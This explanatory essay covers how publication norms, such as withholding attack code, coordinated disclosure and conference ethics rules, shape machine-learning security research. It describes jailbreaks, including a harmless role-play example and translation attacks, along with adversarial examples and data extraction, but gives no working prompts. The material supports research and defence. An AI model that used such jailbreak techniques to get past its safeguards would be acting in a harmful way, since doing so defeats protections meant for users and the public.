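# How publication norms such as withholding attack code shape machine-learning security research

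## What researchers can hold back, and what that could change

Publication norms in machine-learning security are the formal rules and customs about what researchers make public when they find a way to break a machine-learning system (software that learns its behaviour from data). Researchers attack these systems to learn where they fail, but the findings can help people abuse a system as well as repair it, so the field counts as dual-use research. A common compromise is to publish the result but withhold the attack code. Researchers disagree about whether this protects anyone and how it affects the research itself.

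### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Zhang (2026) gives the usual harmless illustration in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, in which small changes to a few pixels in a photograph of a cat lead an image classifier to label it a dog, while a person still sees a cat. Stickers or patterns on real objects can also make a self-driving car's vision system mislabel those objects, which might cause a crash.

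A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its safeguards should block. Suppose a garden centre tells its chatbot never to write "hibiscus". The chatbot refuses a plain request for the word but writes it when a customer asks for a scene in which a botanist recites flower names. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak techniques on eight language models whose weights anyone can download, and role-play of this general type was among the most effective. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

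Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test in which the attack works. Someone or something has to decide what "works" means. This judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version of the formula. For *n* requests and at most *K* attempts at each,

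$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{for some } t \le K,\; J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt *t*, and the judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A request counts as broken if any of its attempts succeeds. If 20 requests out of 50 yield at least one success, the rate is 40%, however many attempts failed along the way.

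The number of attempts, *K*, and the judge, *J*, can both change the result a lot. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety. The judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested a type of attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, on 150 pairs of request and model. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, or 96.0%. When a language model instead graded how specific and convincing the answers were, it counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Without an attack's prompts, answers and judge, readers have little way of telling whether its success rate measures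 specific, convincing answers or only the absence of refusal phrases.

### From a bare warning to an easy tool

The choice is wider than publishing or keeping quiet. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a paper on faked audio, video, images and text, set out a menu of things that researchers can release separately. For an attack paper the menu runs, from least to most, roughly like this:

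1. That a flaw exists. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and kept their methods to themselves.
2. The general idea. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, names the kinds of pretext that worked, such as an academic purpose, and omits the wording.
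3. The full method, with enough steps and settings for a competent reader to rebuild the attack.
4. Working prompts (or, for an image classifier, the altered images), which a reader can use without rebuilding anything.
5. Code that produces such inputs automatically. The team behind *DroidBreaker* (2026), an attack on detectors of malicious Android apps, released its code under a licence that forbids harmful uses.
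6. An easy tool, which a person with no technical training can operate.

The closer a release is to finished software, the more people could misuse it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call it an attention hazard when research alerts people to a possibility they had overlooked, a data hazard when it supplies detail that people with some technical ability can use, and a product hazard when it supplies software that people with almost no technical ability can use. For example, the technique for generating synthetic photographs of faces was available to people able to run it for well over a year before websites offered such faces to everyone.

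Withholding means publishing a result while keeping back some of what a reader would need to repeat it. How much this hinders an attacker depends on which part is missing. Some attacks find their input through an automated search of hundreds of steps, which a reader without the code has to write and debug. Other jailbreaks consist of a paragraph of text, and a reader who has the paragraph needs no code. *BreakFun* (2025) releases no runnable attack code, for safety reasons, but its appendices contain the prompts, datasets and settings that a reader needs to re-implement every result. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out its attack, so concealing the method would add little security. It includes its prompt templates with the harmful content blacked out.

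Maple and colleagues were much more restrictive. They withheld the prompts, templates, code and even the identity of the particular attacks within each published category. They did this partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers can train a model on published test prompts, which raises its score without making it any harder to attack.

Missing code does not always reflect a decision about safety, either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on language-model hacking agents, found that half of the papers released no code, while only 7% described this as a security measure. Researchers on the other papers may have withheld code as a precaution without saying so, or may never have tidied it up.

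### When to publish, and to whom

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for the developer. According to Babbush and Neven (2026) in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, its supporters argue that people who know about a flaw can take care and that publicity pushes developers to fix it. The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, which means telling the affected developer first and publishing after an agreed period, called the embargo.

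Staged release means publishing material in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse or prepare defences. Gated access means giving withheld material only to people who apply and pass vetting. For *PAST2HARM* (2026), a jailbreak study that involved AI-generated images, the researchers notified three developers before submitting the paper, redacted the sensitive images, and reserved the full dataset for vetted safety researchers under a data use agreement.

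The defence-first norm is the expectation that an attack is published only with, or after, some protection against it. It has weak and strong forms. According to Communications of the ACM, members of the Future of Computing Academy proposed in 2018 that authors discuss the negative effects of their work, and that reviewers consider how well they had covered technologies or policies that might offset the harm. Brent Hecht, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios for *Computer science's public safety question* that potentially harmful research should still be published, with such a discussion. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought that suppression could be right in rare cases, such as when a finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Axios also describes a stricter version of the norm, in which authors wait until they can publish an effective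 countermeasure too. This is much harder to meet than a requirement to add a few paragraphs about remedies, because a working countermeasure may take years to develop or never arrive.

Coordinated disclosure has a similar weakness, since it depends on a developer who can fix the flaw. Partnership on AI, a coalition that has written guidance on publishing AI research, points out that it is often unclear whom to tell. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, so there is no developer to notify. Even where the developer is obvious, a repair may be impossible, and experienced people disagree about what to do then. Carlini (2024), a researcher who has broken many published defences, favours going public immediately in his essay *Why I attack* when nobody can patch a flaw, because each day of delay lets more people rely on something broken. Maple and colleagues see an unpatchable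 flaw as a reason for extra care, because an attack on a model that people have already downloaded stays useful to attackers.

The two disagree less than it seems, because they have different victims in mind. Carlini's example is a filter that artists apply to their pictures to stop companies from training models on them. An artist who learns that the filter fails can stop posting pictures, but someone harassed by a stranger using a jailbroken model can do very little about it by knowing that the jailbreak exists.

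### The duty to let others check

All of these restrictions are in tension with the scientific duty to let other people test a result. Partnership on AI acknowledges that withholding works as a safeguard because it makes a result harder to reproduce, which also stops colleagues from validating the work and building on it. Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang, two security researchers writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, want a good attack paper to contain enough detail for readers to learn the attack and perhaps repeat it on other systems, but they also want the vendor to have time to respond first. An embargo can satisfy both wishes, unlike permanent withholding. Conferences have started to ask researchers to explain why they withhold material, and the template for CCS 2026, a large security conference, has authors justify withholding any artifact.

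Researchers can allow some checking without releasing everything publicly. The full artifacts for *ADVERSA* are available on request from its author, so replication depends on one person's answer. Maple and colleagues keep complete records for authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation of MLCommons, the benchmarking group behind the project, has also reviewed the attack code.

In March 2026, Google took the more unusual step of publishing a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical construction that lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing the material behind it. Babbush and Neven's team had worked out how few resources a future quantum computer would need to break the cryptography that most cryptocurrencies rely on, and the proof let the team support this result while keeping its circuit designs secret. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof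 of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), then exploited a weakness in the proof system to produce a proof with better figures than Google's. Google patched the weakness, which did not affect its scientific claims. Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims about counting operations in a circuit, but they are much harder to apply to jailbreaks, whose success depends on a judgement about whether an answer is harmful.

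### What norms could change

Publication norms could affect the pace of research, its direction and its character. These can move separately.

Withholding code slows the pace at which both attacks and defences appear, because attackers and defenders must each spend time rebuilding it, so a slower field is not necessarily safer. The delay may also be short. Others had reproduced and improved Google's secret circuits within about two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

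Publication norms could change which problems researchers choose. A strict defence-first norm might move people from attacks to defences, or persuade them to work on something else. Paper counts give a rough view of these choices. Among works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, about 1.24 to one. Zhang attributes the imbalance largely to incentives other than release norms, because an attack has to work only once to be publishable, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and attackers.

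The character of research includes how researchers write, test and share their work. Redacted examples and ethics statements are easy to see in a paper, but the quality of testing is harder to see. A defence deserves trust only after it has been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat it by someone who knows how it works. If the code for the best attacks is unavailable, the inventors of a defence may test it against their own weaker copy and overstate how well it protects.

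### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Comparing attacks whose authors withheld material with attacks whose authors released everything would probably be misleading, because authors withhold the riskier attacks more often. In an invented example, withholding halves the misuse of any attack. A dangerous attack leads to 20 incidents if released and 10 if withheld, while a mild one leads to four if released and two if withheld. If authors withhold the dangerous attacks and release the mild ones, the comparison shows 10 incidents per withheld attack and four per released attack, so withholding appears to increase misuse even though it halves it.

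Publication decisions do follow risk in this way. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares a jailbreak to coercive control between people, was published partly because jailbreaks already circulate freely. Maple and colleagues scrutinized results on weapons capable of indiscriminate killing especially closely, and for that category they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models. Seeing little harm after the release of a widely known jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what would follow the release of a new and dangerous one. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by assigning treatments at random, but nobody is going to decide at random whether to publish a dangerous attack.

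Comparing periods is not much better, because norms tightened just as the number of targets, users and researchers grew. Carlini recalls that in 2018 he and his colleagues saw little benefit in warning developers before publishing, since hardly anyone used machine-learning models. He became considerably more careful once the models were widely used. Zhang adds that each newly deployed model gives researchers another surface to attack and another easy publication. Attack papers could therefore multiply under stricter norms for reasons unrelated to the norms.

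Much of the relevant activity also leaves no public record. Nobody can count the attacks that researchers decided not to look for, and companies often keep their defences private, so the literature may describe fewer defences than are in use. It is even hard to tell whether attacks have grown stronger, because success rates are difficult to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. To check that, a reader needs the prompts, the attempt limits and the judge, some of which researchers withhold.

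## Theory: when publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

Because counts of misuse are hard to interpret, several scholars have instead asked under what conditions publication would be expected to help or harm. Much of their reasoning comes from cryptography, software security and counterterrorism, and it applies only partly to machine learning.

### Secrecy as a defence

Security researchers have long distrusted security by obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cryptographic system should cause its owners no trouble even if the enemy steals it. The field came to agree with him because, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, people who rely on hiding a design get a false sense of security and lose the outsiders who might have found its weaknesses.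 The same reasoning applies to attack papers. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, so somebody else can still break a system after its developer persuades one researcher to keep quiet.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder. The mistake is to rely on hiding as the main protection. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason for developers not to count on an attack staying secret, but it doesn't require researchers to release their code immediately.

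Openness also helps only if people use it. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code improves security only when people study it and developers fix it promptly. Even in ordinary software the benefit is hard to demonstrate, and *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no clear evidence that searching for flaws had substantially improved software quality.

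Military thinking starts from the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile the two in 2004. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
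| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire's model has no numbers, only rankings of high and low. The model's most useful idea is that secrecy gives little protection against attackers who can probe a defence easily and often, because they will learn its secrets anyway. A hidden trap, by contrast, works well against the first soldier to walk into it. Swire counted firewalls and mass-market software among the defences that attackers can probe repeatedly. A public chatbot seems to belong with them, since anyone can send it prompts all day and study the answers.

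Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They modelled a race between the two to find weak points, in which general information speeds up both sides' searches. Release helps defenders more if the government and the public find and fix weak points faster than terrorists find them. For example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that known terrorists could evade a US border check by degrading their fingerprints. The researchers also proposed scanning more fingers for people with poor-quality prints, which improved the check even against someone who knew exactly how it worked.

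Releasing information about a specific weak point involves a different trade-off, because it makes attackers more likely to know about the weak point but can make their attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose publication raises the chance that attackers know from 50% to 80%, and prompts repairs that cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 30%. If attackers always use the weak point when they know about it, the risk of a successful attack falls from 30% to 24%. If their chance of knowing had started at 20% and still risen to 80%, publication would have doubled the risk, from 12% to 24%.

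Shapiro and Siegel think that telling only the owner about a known weak point can get it repaired without publicizing it, but an owner who suffers only part of the harm from an attack may spend too little on preventing it. They describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left certain weapons out of the threats that power plants must withstand, because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. An AI developer who hears privately about a jailbreak may have a similarly weak incentive to fix it if most of the harm falls on other people.

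### What attackers gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) draws on both analyses to build a framework for AI research. It considers only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse, leaving out other benefits such as scientific progress, so a paper that increases misuse could still deserve publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. If they would, publication helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against answering this with only the most capable attackers in mind. A state intelligence agency may not need the paper, but many less capable people would.

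The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may need equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Research meant to help one side can also help the other. A paper describing a filter that blocks harmful prompts, for instance, may help attackers write prompts that get past it.

Together these factors imply that publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". They draw it as a curve, which one can write roughly as

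$$g(c) = a(c)\,[1 - d(c)]$$

where $a(c)$ is the chance that a person of capability *c* can apply the published knowledge, $d(c)$ is the chance that they would have discovered it without the paper, and $g(c)$ is the chance that publication gives them an ability they would otherwise lack. With purely illustrative figures, a novice who has a 5% chance of applying a paper and no chance of discovering its contents gains 5 percentage points. A competent programmer with chances of 60% and 10% gains 54 points, and a specialist team with 95% and 90% gains 9.5.

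Releasing code shifts the largest gains towards novices. If working code raises a novice's chance of applying the attack to 70%, the novice's gain rises from 5 percentage points to 70, while the specialists' gain can't exceed 10. Withholding code therefore protects mainly against people with little skill, and hardly at all against experts who have the paper.

Researchers often add that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument. They want researchers to choose as they would want the whole field to choose, because if ten teams each publish on the assumption that the other nine will, all ten publish something that each might have preferred to withhold. This is more a rule about responsibility than a prediction of what one team's choice will change. A single team's silence may change nothing, and a team that expects no one else to follow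 the rule has some reason to doubt it.

The excuse is also easy to confuse with the legitimate point that attackers may rediscover a flaw. Carlini and his colleagues found a way to copy part of a language model through its public interface, and he argued for publishing partly because the next person to find it might exploit it quietly. Another group found it independently and published a week after his team. Under the framework, the ease of rediscovery counts in favour of publishing because a criminal could have made the same discovery, but a rival's paper doesn't count.

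### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to defenders, who may already know about a problem or lack the skill to use a paper about it. They then add three factors about the remedy.

Whether publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem. It also depends on whether a solution exists. A superficial change removes some weaknesses, but others are fundamental to the system. Finally, a solution has to spread. A website's owner can fix the code once for every user, whereas other solutions need millions of people to act.

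Software flaws do well on all of these, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Mechanical locks do badly, as became clear in 2003 when a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

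Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This reason applies less to jailbreaks and adversarial examples, which exploit systems that developers may be able to change.

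### GPT-2 and the arguments borrowed from software

AI researchers were already looking to software security for guidance. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether that field's norm of responsible disclosure would extend to AI, whom researchers should notify, and how much notice they should give. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset for fear that people would mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

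In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a staged release. It published progressively larger versions over nine months and gave selected partners early access to study misuse and detection.

The critics also borrowed from software security. Rowan Zellers, whose University of Washington team built the fake-news generator Grover, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that defenders study threats by building them. Training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could easily make its own. Grover also detected its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy. Even so, the team initially shared the largest version only with researchers who applied, and Zellers wanted the field to adopt a form of defence-first norm. The team later opened it to everyone, partly because other groups had by then released large models, a reason close to the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

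*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, showed that outsiders could replicate a model OpenAI had withheld. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling rebuilt the largest GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Aaron Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with software embargoes, which often last about a month. Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

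The more careful replies recognised a trade-off. Soon after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that replication would take at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000. He welcomed the time to prepare but remained undecided, because he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could afford this, while many of the people who might defend against it could not.

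The software analogy was weak here because GPT-2 was a new capability. As with fake video, there was no vendor to warn, and readers' trust in fluent text changed little in nine months. OpenAI developed a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but judged it too unreliable to use alone. Publishing a detector also lets abusers test their text against it. After Grover's detector was used to filter out the most recognisable fake articles, it had more trouble spotting the rest.

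OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model. The delay may have helped, but GPT-2 may also have been too incoherent to be worth abusing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The episode is better evidence of how quickly others can replicate a withheld model, since the students had done so by late August, about six months after the announcement. A staged release can also fail much faster. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

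### Patchable flaws and days of exposure

Attacks on machine-learning systems are closer to software flaws than GPT-2 was, but some are much harder to fix than others. Carlini places flaws on a spectrum from patchable to unpatchable. At the patchable end, the people who built a system can fix it and stop the attack. At the unpatchable end, a fix comes too late. For example, if someone broke a widely used cipher, its designers could produce a new one, but anyone who had already copied files encrypted with the old cipher could read them.

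One can see why this matters by counting days. In Crypto-Gram (2001), his newsletter, Schneier used the term "Window of Exposure" to describe how a flaw develops over time. A simple version counts the days on which attackers have a working attack and users have no patch:

$$E = \max(0,\; P - A)$$

Here *P* is the time from publication to the patch and *A* is the time attackers need to get the attack working. If a patch takes 30 days and attackers need one day with the code but 20 without it, withholding the code cuts exposure from 29 days to 10. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its figures are illustrative.

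| Situation | Exposure with code | Exposure without code | Saved by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch takes 30 days; attackers need 1 day with code, 20 without | 29 days | 10 days | 19 days |
| Missing code also delays the patch by 10 days | 29 days | 20 days | 9 days |
| Attackers can rebuild the attack in under an hour | Almost 30 days | Almost 30 days | Under an hour |
| No patch exists (first year only) | 364 days | 345 days | 19 days |
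| Developer hears 30 days before publication and has a patch ready | None | None | Nothing |

The second row adds the time defenders need to rebuild the attack themselves. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) points out that attackers may benefit from this delay. Withholding shortens exposure only if it delays attackers more than it delays the patch. A researcher can avoid much of the delay to the patch by giving the code to the developer privately, but that doesn't help outside researchers working on a general defence.

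Rebuilding in under an hour is realistic for a jailbreak that is a short piece of text, and researchers have begun to measure how quickly AI systems can rebuild more complicated attacks. The 20-day figure also applies only until the first attacker to succeed shares the code.

Where no patch exists, withholding attack code still provides a 19-day delay, but no fix protects users when it ends, so the delay is useful only if people act during it, for example by moving to another system.

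The last row supports Carlini's advice to tell the vendor first when a flaw is patchable. An embargo removes the exposure entirely if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime and users get the patch at once. Withholding code achieves less than this in every other row. When Carlini and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix its interface before publishing. They usually publish attacks of this kind immediately, because once a developer has released a model trained on private data, no one can take the data back.

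Whether to publish an attack depends on more than whether the flaw can be patched. As a student, Carlini discovered that he could change other students' enrolment at his university. The flaw was simple to fix in principle, but everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years because the attack was trivial to carry out and the students could not switch to another system.

### Three targets

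Coordinated disclosure seems best suited to hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers. Researchers need to tell only one organisation, and it can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. By Swire's reasoning, a public announcement is also less necessary, because a private message reaches the only people who can fix the problem.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no simple and robust equivalent of a software patch. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests or forget certain material, but these methods are unreliable, and a robust repair would probably require expensive retraining. During a 30-day embargo, a developer may therefore block the reported prompt without fixing the general weakness, so that a variant of the prompt still works. When a flaw belongs to a whole class, Carlini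 lets developers fix the specific instances first and then publishes, so that others can learn to avoid the class.

Fixes spread much less well when a model's weights can be downloaded. The developer can publish an improved version, but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the problem that flaws persist in downstream copies, and tentatively agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. Under Swire's model, when there are many independent users and no central authority, only a public announcement can reach all the defenders. But most of them will have no good patch to install.

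The harm from publishing a jailbreak for such a model may still be small. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety training, and that nobody can enforce an output filter on a model running on the user's own computer. Because many attackers already have an alternative to the jailbreak, withholding it is less valuable, unless it also works on hosted models, whose safeguards attackers cannot simply remove.

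The third target is a defence that nobody has deployed, such as a recently published method for resisting adversarial examples. Breaking it exposes no one, so withholding the attack would not reduce anyone's exposure. Publishing the attack can also stop people from adopting the defence or building on it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on the defences in 13 papers. The researchers told all the defences' authors before publishing and offered them the adversarial examples. For 12 of the papers, authors confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. Here advance notice served mainly to catch mistakes, since the researchers knew of no deployed system that relied on these defences. They accepted that their methods might one day help someone break a system in real use, but expected designers of new defences to benefit far more.

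## What conferences require of attack papers

The best time to publish an attack depends on the target and how quickly people can fix it, but conferences have to write general rules for attack papers. Machine-learning and security researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a paper at a leading one can establish a researcher's career, so organisers can impose conditions that a developer could only request. Their rules are good evidence of what the field officially expects, but much weaker evidence of what researchers do, partly because anyone can post a preprint without a conference's permission.

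### Machine-learning conferences

Of the three leading general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), only NeurIPS has a rule specifically for papers that expose a security vulnerability. In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS tells authors to follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure. It also expects every paper to come with enough information for others to reproduce the results. These duties conflict if the owner wants the method kept secret permanently, and NeurIPS does not say which takes priority. Some owners may also have no disclosure procedures.

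The duty to share code is fairly weak in practice. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and a description of the code can count towards reproducibility. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact, but it tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason for rejection. In 2021, it already accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer to the question about code. A jailbreak researcher who withholds code out of caution is therefore asking for no more leeway than companies have had for years.

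NeurIPS also asks for safeguards when releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. It does not explicitly extend this to attack code or prompts. It asks authors whose work could open security vulnerabilities to take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection. This is a mild defence-first norm, since authors can recommend protection without implementing it.

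NeurIPS reviewers who suspect a breach of the code of ethics can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise but cannot reject it. The program chairs, who select papers, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's status, although the attack would already be public by then.

Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, adapted from the NeurIPS code, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks but lets them leave out speculative risks. *Research Ethics* has no vulnerability-disclosure rule of its own and refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. Its only example under "privacy and security" concerns personal information, so a jailbreak author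 who read only this document would not learn of any duty to warn the developer.

ICLR last reviewed its Code of Ethics in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Under the Code, researchers should use reproducible methods and report a system's problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends an ethics statement and a reproducibility statement and encourages authors to submit source code, but requires none of these.

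ICLR's timetable may constrain a jailbreak author more than its ethics rules do. Papers were due on 16 September 2026, and public discussion opened 43 days later, on 29 October. An author who gave a developer 90 days' notice on the day of submission would still have had 47 days of the embargo left when discussion opened. ICLR keeps withdrawn and rejected submissions online permanently, so withdrawing the paper would not have helped. Authors who want a 90-day embargo therefore have to contact the developer well before they submit. They can keep their code private by posting a link that only reviewers and area chairs can see, rather than uploading files with the paper, which become public.

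ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-processing conferences, expresses the defence-first idea more directly. In its guidance, it suggests that authors consider citing work on ways to reduce risk, such as gated release of models and "providing defenses in addition to attacks".

### USENIX Security

Security conferences tend to ask for more. USENIX Security, one of the four leading ones, required every paper for its August 2026 meeting to have two appendices of up to a page each, "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science". The chairs could reject a paper without review if it lacked either one.

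In the ethics appendix, authors normally start by identifying everyone the research or its publication might affect, including companies and the research team. They then describe the possible harms, the ethical principles at stake, what they have done to reduce the harms, and which harms remain. Finally, they justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

USENIX Security warns authors against deciding first and then looking for an argument to support the decision. They cannot just copy an earlier paper's procedure, because a small difference in circumstances may change the answer. Approval from a university's ethics board is not enough, since such boards may know little about computer security. USENIX Security also tells authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes to leave finished research unpublished. The conference programme doesn't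 show how often this happens, because authors who follow this advice don't submit their work.

Authors should report a vulnerability as soon as they find it, usually to the manufacturer, because attackers may find it too. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody before submitting it and have no convincing ethical argument for waiting. The authors must also state whom they told and what happened. NeurIPS lets the system's owner set the timetable, while USENIX Security judges the authors' timetable by its effect on users.

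The rules on sharing are even stricter. USENIX Security introduced an open-science policy in 2025, and for 2026 it required authors to supply their datasets, scripts, programs and source code at submission so that reviewers could use them. Authors could omit an artifact if they explained why. One example USENIX Security gives of a valid reason is to prevent people from using adversarial methods before anyone has deployed defences.

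Reviewers decide whether a reason for withholding material is good enough. Under USENIX Security's call for artifacts, if they disagree with the reason, the authors must share the material or the conference will reject their paper. A good reason for withholding one item does not excuse withholding the rest, so authors who cannot share a proprietary dataset still have to share their source code. For sensitive items, USENIX Security recommends a public archive such as Zenodo, which keeps a permanent copy and lets the authors restrict access. If authors restrict anything that is not sensitive, the conference revokes their paper's acceptance.

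Authors who cannot release their code may ask the conference's artifact committee to check that it works and reproduces the paper's results. The committee's members examine the code in confidence and keep no copy. This gives readers some assurance that the attack works as described, but they still cannot run it against a new defence.

The exception for undeployed defences best suits flaws in hosted chatbots, because authors can release their code once the developer has deployed a fix. With a downloadable model or an unpatchable flaw, that may never happen. USENIX Security sets no deadline for releasing withheld code, so on a literal reading of its rules, authors could withhold it indefinitely.

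Authors may not realise that they have this choice. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, on a separate website about artifacts, warns of immediate rejection for anyone who does not share artifacts publicly and permanently, even after acceptance, and does not mention the exception. An author who read only that website might release code that the main call would have let them withhold.

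Authors can also request an embargo on the paper itself. Those who submitted in August 2025 could delay publication from early 2026 until the conference opened on 12 August that year, giving developers up to 351 days after the submission deadline to prepare.

### Six security conferences compared

*Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and its European counterpart (EuroS&P), CCS and its Asian counterpart (AsiaCCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In the table, "conditional" means that a conference encourages the item without requiring it, or requires it only in certain circumstances.

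| | USENIX | S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
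| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Right to reject for non-compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they differ widely in how much they tell authors beforehand. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS offer only a sentence or two of guidance, so authors have to guess what reviewers want. None of the six unconditionally requires authors to discuss misuse.

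Coordinated disclosure applies only to papers that reveal a vulnerability. Security researchers generally agree that software bugs count as vulnerabilities, but they have been slower to count jailbreaks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* argues that researchers should report jailbreaks too. For nine papers that reported bypassing a model's safeguards, it found no sign that the researchers had told the model's provider.

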